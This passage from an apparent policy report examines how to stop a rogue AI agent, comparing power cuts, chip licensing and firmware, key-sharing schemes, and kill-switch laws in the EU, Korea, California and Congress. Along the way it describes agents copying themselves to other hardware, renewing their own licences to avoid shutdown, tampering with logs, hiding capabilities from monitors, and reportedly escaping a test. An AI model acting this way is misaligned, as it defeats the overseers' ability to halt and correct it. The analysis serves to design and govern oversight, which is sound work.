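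| Stop | What has to work | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's run | The agent's own program | Hardly anyone |
| Have the bank refuse the agent's credential | The bank's check, and the agent must have no other way to pay | Customers waiting for genuine refunds |
| Disconnect the server | The network equipment, on every connection | Everyone using that server |
| Withhold the chips' licences | The circuits on the chips and the authoriser's control of its key | Everyone using those chips |
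| Cut the power after the batteries | The switch | Everyone using that data centre |

Disconnecting even one chip can affect many customers, because a chip may process their requests together. Cutting the power also ends any ordinary programs that an agent has left running on the site, whereas withholding licences stops only the accelerators.

Like a switch, a government order can cut off all users when there is no way to cut off only some. Perez reports that the US government told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It didn't finish restoring access until 1 July.

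Suddenly cutting a data centre's power can also affect people who never use it. When a lot of demand disappears at once, grid operators have to rebalance supply quickly, as they did in Virginia in 2024. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that reliability rules need to be updated to address this risk. Disconnecting one small site should be manageable, but it would be safer to disconnect dozens of large ones in stages, although this would give an agent more time to act.

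### Copies on other hardware

An agent that has copied itself to another data centre survives a power cut at the first. Colgan and colleagues accept this and limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Chip licences could stop copies even when nobody knows where they are running. If every accelerator needed a licence, an authoriser could halt those copies by refusing all renewals, but this would also halt every other AI system on those chips. Petrie suggests that future licences could allow only specific models or approved tasks, so that a chip would block an unapproved copy and continue with other work. Nobody has built this yet, and it wouldn't affect older chips.

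Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open question how widely AI can spread before an off-switch becomes infeasible. One of their examples is a model so capable that an off-switch would no longer be feasible if its developer let anyone download it. The best time to restrict copies is therefore before an incident. Afterwards, hardware controls may only reduce the number of places where a copy can run.

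### Firmware that needs updates

Petrie has also proposed an off-switch that runs in firmware on the security hardware already built into chips. It would be the fastest kind to introduce, but it has the same update problem, because anyone who can get an altered version signed and installed can remove the licence check. According to Ansari, counters that firmware can access are the weakest basis for licensing.

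The security blocks avoid this because their rules and public keys are built into the circuits, where no update can change them. Other software on the chip still carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks, but their security doesn't depend on it. An agent that replaced that software could keep licences from arriving, which would eventually halt the chip, but it couldn't forge one.

The disadvantage is that nobody can repair the circuits. If someone steals the private key, the affected chips will accept forged licences for as long as they work. Petrie therefore recommends different keys for different batches. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. He also wants each chip to contain several kinds of block, based on different forms of cryptography, so that breaking one kind doesn't unlock the whole chip. These are good precautions, but they have to be right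 before production starts.

### Whoever holds the key

A person or government that can refuse licences can shut down a competitor, a critic or another country's economy. Ansari considers this the main objection to disabling chips remotely, and doubts that countries that import chips will accept such control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI proposals, inspects nuclear facilities with the host government's consent but can't shut them down remotely.

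Barnett and Scher suggest that hackers or a misaligned AI system could use an off-switch against other AI systems. Destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie calls for backups of the key in several places. An AI agent that administered the licence server could keep renewing its own licence to avoid shutdown.

One remedy is to divide the key among several parties. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *m* signatures, then *n* − *m* + 1 of them can halt the chips by refusing to sign. With five governments and a threshold of three, any three can keep the chips running or stop them. Requiring all five signatures would let any one government shut down everybody's chips, while requiring only one would let a single government keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of the other four.

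A threshold near the middle protects best against abuse in both directions, but governments must then decide before the licences run out. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out what should happen when a party doesn't respond. For the purpose of stopping a system, silence should count as a refusal, but then a government could halt the chips simply by responding slowly.

### Hospitals on the same machines

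AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of US critical infrastructure, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. In the Brown scenario, the agent attacks hospitals. If one of those hospitals ran its systems in the same data centre as the agent, cutting the power would also harm that hospital.

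This makes officials less likely to act quickly, especially without an agreed threshold. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The blog post *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that AI providers keep safer, weaker models ready to take over when they have to shut down a dangerous one, much as hospitals must have a backup power supply. Perez argues for fallbacks that don't use AI at all. These are more reliable if the problem also affects the weaker models, but staff have to practise using them.

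Either kind of fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. A weaker model in the same building would lose power along with the dangerous one. A model elsewhere would also stop if its chips needed licences from the same authoriser and that authoriser refused all licences. A hospital should therefore know which data centre and chips its fallback uses, and rehearse the switch with the main system turned off. Ticket inspectors could manage with a simpler fallback, such as permission to let passengers through for an evening.

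## Laws and bills that require a stop

A conveyor belt sold in the European Union generally needs an emergency stop, but in most countries the ticket company could legally run its refund agent without one. The few laws on stopping AI systems include little about testing the stop, and none makes clear who may restart the system afterwards.

### Incidents with and without a stop

Perez's finding that about 80% of AI incidents had no stop is based on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and he used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them, and decided some cases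 himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these. In the other 241, people and institutions did most of the stopping:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
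| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

A kill switch in the narrow sense was the rarest kind of stop. In a more typical case, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist messages.

Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632 no stop was in place, which he attributes to missing legal authority in 506 incidents and missing technology in 126. But for agentic systems, he attributes 30 of the 35 gaps to missing technology.

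The 80% is easy to misread because the database collects cases that went wrong, so a stop that prevented all harm would seldom appear in it. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

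The split between law and technology is less certain. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on what could have stopped the system, and Perez changed five of the 24 difficult cases he rechecked on which they had agreed. The split also depends heavily on one coding rule, which classes deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to take them down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those cases counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. The finding about agents depends less on this rule, but it rests on only 35 cases.

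### Seven binding requirements

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that seven included a binding requirement to stop something. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If those thirteen were counted as one, the result would be seven out of 28.

Of the seven measures, only the EU's AI Act, a Korean act and Vietnam's law on AI cover a system that is already running. The others have narrower targets. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. China's rules let regulators suspend a service. Nothing in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

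Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports any power to stop the model.

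### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that the system halts in a safe state. The supplier must build in this control, and the company using the system must appoint the overseers. The act doesn't define "safe state".

High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but refunding train tickets would probably not qualify. The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

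Even then, a weak stop function might satisfy the act. The supplier must assess its oversight measures in writing before the system goes on sale, but nobody has to confirm that a system has halted. A framework's cancel function might pass as "a similar procedure", although Khan's tests showed that an action can still take effect after a cancellation. One of the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, comes closer to what a safety engineer would want by calling for constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital can guide a court but isn't binding on its own, so technical standards would have to turn the phrase into a requirement that inspectors can test.

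Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. The duty to keep the logs doesn't prevent the system from accessing or changing them.

Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the ticket company's agent. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power concerns whether a model is on the EU market, not whether it is running. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so withdrawing a product from sale would not have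 stopped them.

### A record of every change to safety software

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closer to addressing a system that maintains its own stop mechanism. It applies to machines that manufacturers place on the market from 20 January 2027, so it would cover a new conveyor belt at the parcel depot but not the ticket company's website.

Under Annex III of the regulation, manufacturers must identify the software and data that a machine's safety depends on, and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it has installed. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in the software or change to its configuration, authorised or not. A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload, in case the authorities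 ask for it. Machines whose control systems go on changing their own behaviour must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

If an AI agent that maintains the depot's safety controllers set the restart to automatic during an update, an older machine might not record the change. A machine that complies with the regulation would have to record it, even though the agent had permission to make the change, and an inspector could compare the installed version with the approved one.

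But the regulation doesn't require the log to be kept outside the machine, so an agent with administrator rights might be able to alter it unless the depot uses a separate logging server. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", a term that doesn't obviously cover an agent the owner has put in charge of maintenance.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korean law has provided for an emergency shutdown since 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Purely financial harm, such as false refunds, would not meet this condition. Anyone who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to.

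The same article lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a lawful request that it cannot carry out. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require a shutdown function either. It lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation, and it provides for funding research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

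### California's veto and its order

SB 1047, a California bill that came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training, the model and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar shutdown capability.

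Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to R Street's *California's AI Contradiction*, he argued that regulation should rest on evidence and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a model, whatever its use. That criticism is fair for some safety duties but weaker for a shutdown duty, because a developer can't know in advance which use will go wrong.

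Newsom returned to the idea in executive order N-9-26, issued on 18 September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, says the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most capable models, according to Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. Newsom also named four expert advisers. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes another proposal under consideration, to place independent verifiers inside AI companies.

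Under the order, officials are also to check regularly that the kill switch works, Stan reports. These checks are valuable because an update can break the switch without anyone noticing. But recommendations don't bind companies, so the order alone doesn't oblige any developer to build one.

### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would not cover the ticket company, but it might cover the developer of the model that the company's agent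 uses.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after one of four kinds of incident:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
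- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The damage threshold is high. If the ticket agent issued a thousand false $80 refunds a minute, it would reach $100 million in about 21 hours. The other three conditions matter more, because the Secretary could act on them before anyone suffered harm.

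After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify users where practical, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. Neither the AI Act nor Korea's Article 60 contains such a check. The check would be even stronger if the operating data had to come from a source that the AI system can't alter.

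The bill's requirements are weaker before an emergency. Companies must maintain the stop but don't have to test it on a schedule. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A kill switch could therefore be broken for years and fail when the Secretary ordered its use, and the company wouldn't be in violation if it repaired the switch within 30 days of discovering the defect. The safety relay on a conveyor belt is much stricter, since it prevents the belt from starting until someone has replaced a welded contactor.

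The four conditions also exclude incidents during structured testing. Stan connects the bill with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered those agents, because they were taking a test when they broke out. The government could reply that the testing exception requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress could settle this by stating that the exception ends when a system reaches outside its test.

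Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, according to Stan. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | Korea's Article 60 | California's SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, but the stop button isn't required until December 2027 | Law | Vetoed | Bill |
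| Who must be able to stop what | Suppliers must build a stop into high-risk systems | Nobody | Developers: training, the model and derivatives they control | Large developers: output, access and the whole system |
| Who may order a stop | The Commission, but only to take a model off the market | The head of any central agency | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Check that the stop works | Written assessment before sale | None | Yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance | Verification after an order |
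| Records | Automatic logs, for at least six months | None | The safety plan and its revisions | Model weights and operating data, after an order |

None of the four laws and bills specifies who may restart a system after an emergency stop, or on what evidence. A company that complied with a stop order could face no rule about what it must repair before restarting the system, unless the order itself set a condition.

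### Who should hold the power

Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). Kennedy's bill would leave that decision to companies. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

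The argument for leaving stops to the companies is that they know their systems and can act fastest. They also account for the largest group of stops in Perez's study. But a company loses money while its system is off, and it usually controls the evidence that would justify a stop. Constantin reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown but didn't give them the incident logs. There may be good security reasons to withhold such logs from politicians, but someone outside the company still needs to see them so that the company isn't the only one able to judge whether a stop is justified.

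Governments can misuse the power too. In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models. They cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Nobody has published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process. An official could issue a similar order to punish a company for its politics, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

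This is a reason to write a good law on stopping AI rather than to have none. In June, the government acted without such a law by using export controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least list the permitted grounds for an order and require a report to Congress, but its safeguards against a wrongful order are weak. Only the Secretary who issued the order could reconsider it, and the system would stay off in the meantime. The company's request for reconsideration would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year.

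Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch. The full headline describes the superintelligences as "created in the US". A British minister can't switch off a model in Texas, but a British order could cut off an agent's access to any British bank or server it uses. A national stop would protect people against part of the danger, but it would also disconnect some harmless users.

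Perez proposes requiring the companies that control each part of a system, including cloud providers, to maintain a way to stop it. A public authority could order them to use it when serious harm was imminent. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons and set conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short time unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and the company could get a prompt review.

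An expiry date is a sensible protection against political use, since an official couldn't keep a rival's system off by doing nothing. But it also makes the stop reset itself, which HSE advises chemical plants to avoid. If the authority missed the deadline, a dangerous system could come back on with its fault unrepaired. The law could let the government's order expire but keep the system off until a named person outside the team that runs it had certified the repair. The June case is a rough precedent, because access to Anthropic's models returned in stages after the company had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.
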